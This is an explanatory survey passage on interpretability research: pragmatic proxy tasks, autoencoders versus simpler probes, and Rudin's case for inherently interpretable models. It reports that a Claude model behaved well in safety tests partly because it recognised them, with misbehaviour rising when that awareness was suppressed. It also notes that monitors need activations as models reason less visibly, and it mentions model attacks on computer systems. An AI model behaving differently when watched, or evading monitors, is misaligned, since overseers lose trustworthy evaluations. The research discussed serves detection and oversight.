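Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a less hopeful conclusion a year earlier. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse engineer networks completely. The reasons included self-repair and the reconstruction error of autoencoders, which showed no sign of disappearing. The team now judges its methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for problems expected with future ones.

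The team had spent much of 2024 reducing autoencoders' error for a given number of active latents, and later found it hard to say what these improvements meant. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, it had expected that on unfamiliar data, probes on latents would work better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda said that autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods do better when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

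Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, similarly found that single units they selected without any training detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Google DeepMind's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but it often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations for two prompts, one about a test and one about a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This made the test more informative, even though the researchers didn't know in detail how the model recognises tests.

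Success on a task doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation showed for attributions. Subtracting the vector might have changed the model's behaviour in some way other than making it less aware of the test, and Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the pragmatic aim but adds that a benchmark of usefulness needs null models too. A natural null model here would be to subtract a random vector of the same length.

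In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected to the aim itself, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team leaves room for curiosity, but Nanda recommends checking after about two weeks whether exploration has produced something that an objective task can confirm. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to another criticism, that interpretability has contributed little to progress in AI, with examples including Zeiler and Fergus's improvement of an ImageNet network in 2013.

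Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term attempt to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

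One reason is that developers may become less able to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so monitors increasingly need to examine its activations. Another reason is that developers need to investigate unwanted behaviour, including attacks by models on real computer systems. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on which factors in the context drove a model's decision. Input attribution was meant to identify those factors, but investigators can now also study what the model computed from them.

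### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin rejects the premise that all these approaches share, and argued in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), and again in 2026, for models that people can understand directly. An explanation that agreed with a black box on every input would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. A short list of rules or a points system is its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful to the model. Rudin also disputes that such models must be less accurate, especially for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning.

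The argument is strongest for decisions like loan applications. If a lender's points system is as accurate as its neural network, the lender loses no accuracy by using it, and a rejected applicant can check every step. But a simple form doesn't guarantee that a model is interpretable. Lipton's objection to linear models with very many inputs applies here, and the dispute over attention showed that a visible part of a model can be misleading when other parts have already mixed the information.

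An inherently interpretable design is not yet an option for large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* pursues this approach, but in 2025 Google DeepMind saw no sign that such techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models.
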